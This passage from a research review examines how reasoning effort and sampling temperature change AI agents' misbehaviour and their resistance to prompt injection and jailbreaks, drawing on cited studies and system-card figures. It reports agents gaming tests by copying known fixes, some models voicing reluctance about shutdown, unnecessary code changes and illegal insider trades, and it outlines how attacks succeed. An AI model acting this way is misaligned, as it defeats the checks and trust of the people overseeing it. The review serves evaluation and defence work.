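This fits the idea that more reasoning helps a model find an exploit, but it is weaker evidence on whether the model justifies the exploit to itself. Programmers often read a project's history for good reasons, and an agent that investigates more thoroughly will come across the fix more often, even if it never sets out to cheat. Reading the fix counts as specification gaming whatever the agent intended.

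Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on the same test. According to MIRI, the auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. Without the same audit at low effort, we can't tell how much of this copying is due to the effort setting.

Higher effort might reduce gaming if it helped the agent succeed honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that coding models rarely cheat on easy problems, and that they usually try an honest solution first and start searching the project's history when they get stuck. An agent that reasons more should get stuck less often on moderately difficult tasks, and so have less reason to cheat. This could not happen in four of the eight environments described above, because they have no honest solution. The coding tasks contain a wrong test, the data entry task has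 an empty file, and no set of valid sales reaches the quota. The suite may therefore make high effort look worse than it would on ordinary work, where most tasks can be completed honestly.

### Honesty, restraint and shutdown

Studies of other kinds of misbehavior better support the idea that reasoning lets a model reconsider. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models chose the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. They chose it more often after reasoning, and generally more often still when the prompt asked for 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning instead of one.

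Most of these were small open models without special training in reasoning, and they only recommended an action rather than carrying it out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about going from no reasoning to some reasoning than about changing a modern agent's effort setting.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that honesty is the more stable answer in these models, and that almost any extended reasoning tends to move them toward it. In this explanation too, the models are not quite thinking better of lying. The researchers gave another model the reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and asked it to predict the choice. It was right about 97% of the time when the reasoning led to honesty, but did no better than chance when it led to deception. Rewording the question or sampling a new answer often turned a deceptive choice into an honest one, and much less often did the reverse. If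 reasoning does move models toward their more stable answer, the effect could differ where that answer is a bad one. For example, more reasoning might move a model that has learned to pass tests by any means toward exploiting them.

In a preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit made OpenAI's o4-mini more permissive by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. The experiment had just ten trials per combination of conditions, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

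More reasoning did little to stop agents from making unnecessary changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini received reports of bugs that did not exist, and the right response was to leave the code alone. It did so 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra high. The rate rose with each increase in effort, but the total gain of 4.3 points was smaller than the margin of error, which was about 7 points. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. The paper concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable, and that more reasoning does not make up for leaving that instruction out.

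The effect of longer reasoning on answers about being shut down depended on the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would mind being turned off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to continue. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described some reluctance, though it also questioned whether the reluctance was real.

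The shutdown questions were one of 15 sets of safety questions, and the researchers focused on them because they showed the clearest trend. Most of the other sets gave flat or noisy results. With that many sets and several models, a few trends would appear by chance. The questions also measure what a model says about itself, which may not match what an agent does with tools. On some questions about accepting correction, several models gave worse answers as soon as they reasoned at all, then changed little as reasoning increased. In the gaming tests, by contrast, the Claude models' results were worst or joint worst with reasoning turned off. In both cases, "no reasoning" behaves like a separate condition, so it is a poor substitute for low effort.

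### Runs that are long by themselves

A tester who has runs at only one effort level might try a shortcut, and compare the runs in which the model happened to reason a lot with those in which it reasoned little. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, show why this can give the wrong answer. They ask whether a model's mistakes are consistent or scattered, and split its error into two parts:

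$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from one try to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance has an incoherence of 1.

The researchers asked each model many questions, each at least 30 times, and split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern. But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget on a set of graduate-level science questions, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

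So longer reasoning went with more scattered errors when the model chose the length, and usually with slightly fewer when the effort setting increased it. This is probably because a model often reasons for a long time when it is struggling, whereas a higher budget gives it room to check its work on every question. The same distinction applies to misbehavior. If the longest runs in a test contain the most gaming, the agent may have been struggling in those runs, and raising the effort on all runs would not necessarily produce more gaming.

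Gema and colleagues also separated the two cases. In one setup they asked for more reasoning, and in the other they let the model decide how much to reason and ranked five answers to each question by length. Asking has its own weakness, because the request to Claude and the open models combined a number of tokens with phrases such as "think harder". The wording of the prompt therefore changed along with the amount of reasoning, and could account for some of the effect.

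### Ability, run length and test awareness

Even when testers change only the effort setting, misbehavior can rise for reasons other than worse judgment. At low effort, an agent may behave well because it cannot find a way to misbehave. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put the answer to a word game in a file and, in six steps, made the file harder to reach, from lying in the open to being encrypted and buried among many folders. Gaming fell at each step. Two of the five models read the file in every run when it was in the open and in none at the harder levels, though they had not become more honest. If higher effort helps an agent search, it will raise the gaming rate in such a test even if the agent is no more willing to cheat.

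High effort can also make an agent less able to act. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of rounds at low effort and 3.0% at high. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and hit the 20-step limit in 91.9% of the rounds it failed. Like Laboratory A's agent, it might look well behaved only because its runs end too early. *AM-Bench* (2026) partly addresses this problem by separately scoring whether the agent showed awareness of the chance to misbehave, which helps distinguish agents that declined the chance from those that overlooked it.

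Agents have more chances to misbehave in longer runs, and higher effort lengthens runs more on some tests than on others. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort increased the number of turns on the coding test SWE-bench Verified but left it almost unchanged on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A test like τ²-bench can therefore nearly isolate the effect of more reasoning from the effect of more turns.

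Longer runs seem to explain only a small part of why GPT-5.6-sol read the fix more often at higher effort. Sun and colleagues found that the average run almost doubled in length from low effort to xhigh. If every call had the same chance of opening the fix, a rate of 15.9% in the shorter runs would rise to about 28% in the longer ones, far below the 75% they observed. This estimate is rough because the run lengths come only from tasks that the model solved at every effort level, and because looking for the fix also adds calls.

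Researchers can also adjust for length statistically. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that negotiating agents were 2.9 points more likely to misbehave toward the other side when their user was present. Negotiations with a user also ran longer, and misbehavior rose with length. Adjusting for the number of turns reduced the gap to 2.0 points, so length accounted for about a third of it. The same method would work for effort when the question is whether reasoning changes the agent's decisions. A company choosing an effort level doesn't need the adjustment, because longer runs are part of the effect of raising effort.

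More reasoning may also help an agent notice that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched for cases where models said so and found very few, but they could see only part of the reasoning, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Counting such remarks at each effort level would not be enough to show whether more reasoning helps models notice tests, because a model that writes more has more chances to mention one.

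It isn't clear whether awareness of being tested would make agents misbehave more or less. The same paper cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing expressions of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it misbehave more in some cases. If reasoning effort increases awareness, a test at high effort could make the agent look safer than it is in use. But *Coding or Cheating?* describes models that recognized the artificial setting and continued to cheat, so awareness may not restrain models from gaming a coding test.

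### How to separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would let an agent work at medium effort until the exploit is in plain view, for example until it has opened the grading script and its honest attempt has failed. The testers would then copy the whole state of the run and continue from the copy many times, half at low effort and half at high, with the same number of calls left. Every continuation would start with the same knowledge and have the same room to act, so a difference in gaming would come from how the agent decides. Complete runs at both effort levels, with and without a fixed number of calls, would show how much finding the exploit and working longer add. The explanations predict different results:

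| If higher effort mainly… | Gaming should… |
|---|---|
| helps the agent find exploits | rise in complete runs, but not in the copied ones |
| helps it justify exploits | rise in the copied runs too |
| lets it reconsider | fall in the copied runs |
| makes runs longer | rise in complete runs, but not when all have the same number of calls |
| makes it more aware of being tested | stop changing with effort once the prompt tells every agent that it is in a test |

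The experiment should include both impossible tasks and tasks with an honest solution, since more effort may reduce gaming only when an honest solution exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual standard of significance, a tester would need about 680 independent runs at each effort level, compared with ten per condition in the profit experiment. Repeating a single prompt would not be enough, because the effect differs so much between tasks.

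Developers are in the best position to test for misbehavior at several effort levels, since they already test capability that way. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model, lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam at five levels, from 43.0% at low to 55.4% at xhigh and 54.7% at max. For cheating on impossible coding tasks, it lists a single default rate of 45%, which fell to 12.5% when the prompt told the model not to cheat. Running those tasks at all five levels would show whether the 45% rate holds when a user sets the model to low effort.

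## Reasoning effort and resistance to attack

Unlike the tests described so far, tests of attacks involve someone trying to make the agent misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user tries to talk a model out of its rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads while working for someone else. Agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because they read a lot of material written by strangers and can act on it. If the target's reasoning effort changes how often these attacks work, a test at one setting may be a poor guide to the risk at another.

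### OpenAI's study of o1

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* that more reasoning made two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The researchers varied how much the models reasoned and, depending on the attack, how long a hostile text the attacker could write, how many attempts it could make (up to 25) or how many injections it could plant on a web page. The models had no training against these particular attacks.

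In one group of tests, the prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage and solve a math problem. The attacker wrote the passage and won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. The attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, however long the passage was. In another test, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained the answer and injected instructions to output a certain word. More reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings.

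In both tests it is obvious what the model should do. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely to an attack: it can tell the parts of its input apart, rules exist that cover the case, it knows those rules, and it applies them correctly. Their evidence that reasoning helps concerns only whether the model applies the rules correctly.

Reasoning helped much less when the rules were open to interpretation. An automated attacker seeking harmful information usually got something useful within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned, often by rewording the request until it looked harmless. The researchers attribute these results partly to their grader, which counted some answers as successful attacks even though they broke none of OpenAI's rules.

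Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences among the middle levels mean little. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. Of these prompts, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

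A model can also reason more or less than the tester requests. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made the model reason less. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. They also found that, at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length. In those longest cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Requesting more reasoning still made attacks less successful on average. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in the scattered errors they measured, which fell on average when more reasoning was requested but rose when the model reasoned unusually long.

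### When the attacker can see the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from users, so an attacker saw only the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that protection. They tested 12 small open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software made a model answer at once when it reached its budget, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it tried to finish early.

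These models behaved much like OpenAI's when judged only by their final answers. As its reasoning budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data. More reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests.

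The result reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for harmful content in the reasoning itself. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B resisted about 90% of prompt injections with a budget of 100 tokens and fewer than 20% with 16,000. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a text of *L* tokens is

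$$P(L) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance is at least 1% for 100 tokens and at least 80% for 16,000. The risk per token is not really constant, but lengthening a text cannot remove harmful content already in it, so the measure almost guarantees that longer reasoning will look worse. It also counts a model as failing if the model carries out an injected instruction in its reasoning but leaves the result out of its answer.

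Wu and colleagues accept that this matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker usually cares about what the model finally does. It matters more when the attacker wants a secret or dangerous information, because the attacker can get it just by reading the reasoning. Commercial models that show users a summary of their reasoning can leak information in a similar way. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that these summaries sometimes contained sensitive material that the final answer correctly withheld.

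Hiding the reasoning does not help if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools while reasoning, then exposed them to injected instructions to make unsafe calls. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reason resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This is their most relevant experiment for agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting and often can't undo their actions. But the tools were imaginary, and the models had not been trained to use them this way, so the drop may be larger or smaller in real agents.

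### When the attack is too strong

More reasoning also did little to protect o1 from images that an attacker had altered slightly to make the model misread them. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the most reasoning OpenAI tried lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 46% to 39%. They argue that a model can't apply a rule to an input it has already misunderstood. More reasoning should therefore help most when the attacked input resembles something from the model's training.

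They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that reads images. One version had little or no training against doctored images, one had moderate training and one had extensive training. Each image contained a written instruction meant to hijack the model. An attacker with full access to the model's internals also adjusted the pixels over 300 rounds to make the model repeat that instruction. The researchers measured how unlikely the model still was to produce the attacker's text, so a higher score means more resistance.

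Telling the model to ignore any text in the image raised the score of the extensively trained version from 12.4 to 21.1. The warning made almost no difference to the moderately trained version (7.0 without it and 7.2 with it) and did not stop the attack on the least trained version. This experiment varied the instructions, not the amount of reasoning, but InternVL 3.5, which does reason at length, showed the same pattern. More reasoning gave it little protection before McDonald and colleagues trained its image-processing part to resist doctored images, and a good deal afterwards.

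If this is right, the effect of reasoning effort measured on one model may not apply to a model with different training, or to the same model under a stronger attack. The evidence comes from images, and some of it involves attackers who could see inside the model, which users of commercial models can't do. *SecInfer* (2025) found that existing methods that use more computation when answering gave only limited protection against prompt injection in general.

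### Claude agents with thinking on and off

To test how reasoning affects agents' resistance to attack, Anthropic runs prompt injections against the same model with "extended thinking" (its name for reasoning before answering) on and off, and reports the results in its system cards. Attacks on coding agents and on agents that operate a computer's graphical interface come from Shade, the security company Gray Swan's automated tool, which learns from failed attacks. Attacks on browser agents come from Anthropic's own automated attacker or from professional red-teamers.

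The table shows the percentage of single attack attempts that succeeded, first with thinking and then without, before Anthropic added any safeguards. The first three rows come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and the other four from the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). The later card used stronger attacks for coding and browsing, so figures in those columns are comparable only between rows from the same card.

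| Model | Coding (with / without) | Browser (with / without) | Computer use (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3 / 31.6 | 20.45 / 16.23 | 41.8 / 19.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 6.40 / 5.06 | 28.0 / 35.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 17.8 / 20.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71 / 45.26 | 50.7 / 47.3 | 12.0 / 14.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34 / 10.43 | 40.0 / 41.1 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 / 17.44 | 31.5 / 17.8 | 7.14 / 6.21 |
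| Mythos Preview | 0.0 / 0.03 | 5.9 / 3.7 | 0.43 / 0.39 |

In coding, thinking helped every model that the attacker could break regularly. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, Shade broke Opus 4.8 at least once in 38 scenarios without thinking and in 23 with it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had almost no room to improve. The newer Claude Opus 5 also showed no benefit. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of attempts against it succeeded with thinking and 0.41% without, in 13 and 8 of the 40 scenarios respectively. This difference is too small to show that thinking hurts.

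In the browser, thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable. At least one attack succeeded in 81 of 129 test environments with thinking and in 60 without, a gap that would be unusual by chance. A tester who knew only the coding results for Opus 4.8 would advise turning thinking on, despite its effect in the browser. The differences for the other models were smaller. Most of these models were also more vulnerable with thinking, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better with it.

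The computer-use results are mixed. With thinking on, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Sonnet 4.5, somewhat less often against Opus 4.5, and about as often against the later models. There were only 14 test cases, so one case can noticeably change a result. It appears from the figures that the single-attempt rate is an average over 200 attempts at each case. If so, Mythos Preview's two results amount to 12 and 11 successes in 2,800 attempts each.

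The full computer-use results for Opus 4.6 show how little thinking changed compared with the number of attempts.

| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1 attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Without thinking | 20.0% | 85.7% | 10.0% | 64.3% |

At 200 attempts, the gap between the two rows is one test case out of 14, both with and without safeguards.

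Gray Swan also ran a separate benchmark of agents that use tools, with 19 scenarios and attacks that had already worked on several models. Within 100 attempts, an attacker had a 21.7% chance of success against Opus 4.6 with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic said this differed from earlier Claude models and it could not find the cause because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private. Opus 4.8 was more resistant with thinking on the same benchmark, with an attack success rate of 9.6%, compared with 14.4% without. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy for recent models and its results noisy, so neither gap is strong evidence that thinking affects resistance to attack.

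### How the attacker changes the comparison

Anthropic's computer-use tests show how a weak attacker can exaggerate the benefit of thinking. Against the original version of Shade, Opus 4.5 with thinking resisted all 200 attempts in every test case, while without thinking it failed in 28.6% of cases. Against a stronger version, it failed in 78.6% of cases with thinking and 85.7% without, so thinking helped only slightly. McDonald and colleagues' account predicts that the benefit would shrink in this way, though the attacks here were quite different from theirs.

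In coding, by contrast, the weaker attacker succeeded too rarely to show the benefit of thinking. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its single-attempt success rates against Sonnet 4.6 were 0.0% with thinking and 0.1% without. For the attacker that Gray Swan later trained on that model and others, the rates were 12.71% with thinking and 45.26% without. The 0% results for Opus 4.6 in the first table come from the older coding attacker, so they don't show whether thinking would help that model against a stronger attack.

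The way the attacks were developed may also favor one setting. For the browser tests in the Opus 4.8 card, red-teamers developed attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models. If the red-teamers worked with thinking turned on, they would have kept the attacks that work on a model that reasons, and a model without thinking would look safer than it is.

### Why reasoning can help or hurt

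Reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that an instruction came from a web page and not from its user, and to check whether following it would serve the user's task. This should work best when the instruction is plainly out of place, as in OpenAI's math tests. But more reasoning may also lead an agent to justify following an injected instruction that looks like a necessary step in the task. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the attacker has disguised the instruction.

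Reasoning can also make an agent better at carrying out an attack once it has been fooled. In one of OpenAI's math tests, the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it couldn't follow the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded more often with somewhat more reasoning, then less often as reasoning increased further. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, so an agent that is fooled but fails to do what the attacker wants counts as safe. Opus 4.8 may therefore be no easier to fool with thinking on, but better at completing the attack once fooled. The user would be harmed either way, but the remedy would be different.

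Reasoning helped Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8 in coding but not in browser or computer use. Another possible reason for this difference is that coding agents read injections as text, while browser and computer-use agents often see them in screenshots. Reasoning also did little for o1 against doctored images. This explanation is a guess, because a legible instruction in a screenshot is very different from an image with altered pixels. It also doesn't fit Opus 4.5, which did better with thinking in computer use.

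Part of the browser result could come from how Anthropic counts injections. Agents take different routes through a website, so Anthropic leaves out injections that the agent never saw. If thinking changes the route, it also changes which injections are counted. A tester could separate these explanations by recording whether the agent saw the injection, whether it recognized it as one, whether it began to comply and whether it finished. If thinking mainly makes agents more competent, it should raise the share of attacks that they complete after starting, but not the share that they start.

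These comparisons don't show how resistance to attack differs between low and high effort, because the system cards report results only with thinking on or off. For specification gaming and questions about accepting correction, turning reasoning off behaved like a separate condition, not like the lowest level of effort, and the same could be true here. The studies that varied the amount of reasoning used o1 or small open models, which are much weaker than current agents. For newer models, a comparison with thinking off may not be possible, since Mythos 5 runs with thinking enabled.

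In most of these tests, the choice of model and safeguards mattered more than whether the model used thinking. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% with thinking, and from 17.8% to zero without it. In coding, Mythos Preview without thinking was far harder to attack than Opus 4.8 with it. The safeguards helped much less in computer use. With thinking on, 7.14% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded when there were no safeguards and 5.11% when there were. With thinking off, the safeguards cut the rate from 6.21% to 3.75%.

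## Temperature and chance

Anthropic's computer-use tests had only 14 test cases, so some of the differences between thinking on and off could easily be due to chance. Much of the chance in such tests comes from how the software picks each token, and temperature controls how random that choice is.

Before each choice, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

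$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This is the earlier temperature formula, written with scores instead of probabilities. Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has only two options, refuse and comply, and refuse scores 3 points higher. The probability that it complies is then

$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3/T}}$$

| Temperature | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
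| 0.5 | about 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 12% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, because it would divide by zero. Software usually treats 0 as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

Raising the temperature brings the two probabilities closer to 50%, so it doesn't always favor the harmful option. If "comply" had the higher score, the model would always comply at temperature 0 and would refuse more often as the temperature rose.

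A setting called top-p also affects the choice. The software keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them for their combined probability to reach *p*. If top-p is 0.95, the model in the example never complies at temperature 1, because "refuse" alone has a probability of 95.3%. At temperature 1.5, it still complies 12% of the time.

### What a test at temperature 0 can miss

If 1,000 users send this request to the model at temperature 1, about 47 of them will get a harmful answer. A test at temperature 0 would find no harmful answers, however many times the testers repeated it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of hidden behavior at a default temperature of 0.8, where models that had refused a request sometimes gave an unsafe answer to the same request later.

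Testers often choose temperature 0 anyway because it makes results easier to repeat. For example, when *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compared 13 models on older safety tests, it ran the tests with fixed prompts at temperature 0, with one answer per prompt.

A test with many different prompts may miss less. Suppose "refuse" leads by 3 points on 90 prompts and "comply" leads by 3 points on the other 10. The model complies with 10% of the prompts at temperature 0 and about 14% at temperature 1. With 50 prompts of each kind, the rate would be 50% at both temperatures, even though the response to every prompt would be less predictable at temperature 1.

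Experiments with real models show something similar. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing the temperature and related settings could make open-weight models, which anyone can download, answer many harmful requests they normally refused. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful prompts and 49 combinations of settings. They found that most of the increase came from how the earlier study counted successes, because it had sampled 392 answers per prompt and scored only the most harmful one.

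When Chouldechova and colleagues counted one answer per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others that had almost never worked. These small increases make little difference to someone who asks once, but they help an attacker who can ask many times.

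The effect of temperature also depends on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack on chat models worked much more often at temperature 1 than at 0, while another succeeded too rarely to show a clear trend.

### How often the same prompt gets a different decision

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chat models change their decision about the same harmful request. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A random seed is the starting number for the software's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same series of draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as refusing, partly complying or complying.

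The table shows the flip rate, the share of prompts whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

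The models did not fully comply more often when their decisions flipped more. They fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers, though Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. Many flips were only between refusing and partly complying. Across the 20 answers to each prompt, decisions flipped at least once for 24.9% of prompts, but for only 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals. Decisions varied most where the rules are unclear. About 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed.

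Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority of all 20 on 7.5% of prompts (the paper also gives this as 7.6%). When Larsen compared only answers at the same temperature, the figure was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

The 1.3% shows only that answers at temperature 0 agree with one another. It doesn't show how well they predict what users will see at temperature 1, so it doesn't establish that testing at 0 is better. Using the majority answer as the correct one also hides rare failures. If a model complies with a request for a weapon in 4 of 20 answers, the majority label is "refuse", and a tester who sees one refusal is counted as having judged the prompt correctly.

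Some of the flips came from the judge. Even when Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer five times at temperature 0, the judge labeled the copies inconsistently for 9 of 154 prompts. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. It ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

### Why runs at temperature 0 still differ

Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0 for only 17.6% of the prompts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this kind of variation to changes in server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. This slightly shifts the model's scores for possible next tokens, and when two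 tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 responses were identical.

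In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, which also accepts a seed for each request. Testers who run a model on their own servers can therefore repeat its answers exactly at the temperature its users will have, instead of at 0. They may still need to keep the hardware the same. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), earlier research found that the number and type of chips can change a reasoning model's answers even at temperature 0.

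### How chance builds up over a run

A harmful action that is very unlikely at any one step can become likely over a long run. If the probability is the same at each step, the chance that an agent takes the action at least once grows with the number of steps, following the formula that Wu and colleagues applied to harmful tokens.

Suppose the harmful action scores 7 points below the safe one, instead of 3.

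| Temperature | Chance at one step | Chance in a run of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 0.0001% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 8.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.93% | 61% |

A chatbot with these scores that answers once at temperature 1 would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, while an agent would fail in about one run in 12. Real runs are less regular than this estimate assumes. Many steps offer no chance to do harm, and an agent may notice a mistake and undo it. But a mistake also stays in the text the agent reads at every later step, which can make another mistake more likely.

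An early random choice can also affect every later step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund request. At temperature 0.5, the agent has an 86.9% probability of looking up the order next and a 0.1% probability of denying the request. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 45.3% and 7.9%. The agent then chooses its next action based partly on the result of the last one. Reusing a random seed doesn't guarantee the same run, because a web page or database may have changed since the first run.

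Bjarnason and colleagues measured where two runs of a coding agent on the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0, which is still within about the first 1% of the run. Another model, Qwen3-32B, had to add a feature to a piece of web software in two runs at temperature 0. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then it planned to "search for" the relevant code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

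Lowering the temperature to 0 did not make the overall scores steadier either. Across 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten passes through the same 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester typically needs about 9 passes per agent to reliably detect a real difference of 2 points, and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

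Other kinds of agents vary as well. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On the roughly 42% of tasks it solved in some runs but not all, a single run could have shown either success or failure.

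### Temperature in safety tests of agents

Most of these experiments measured only whether agents succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also counted harmful mistakes, such as wrong refunds, but did not compare temperatures. There is much less evidence on how temperature affects misbehavior in agents than in chat models.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) measured the effect of temperature most directly, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put seven models in the role of a trading agent that can make an illegal trade on inside information, and ran the scenario 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, and somewhat fewer at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above, so testing only at temperature 0 would have made both models look fairly safe.

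Temperature had little effect on several of the other models. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59% to 76% of runs, and did so slightly less often as the temperature rose.

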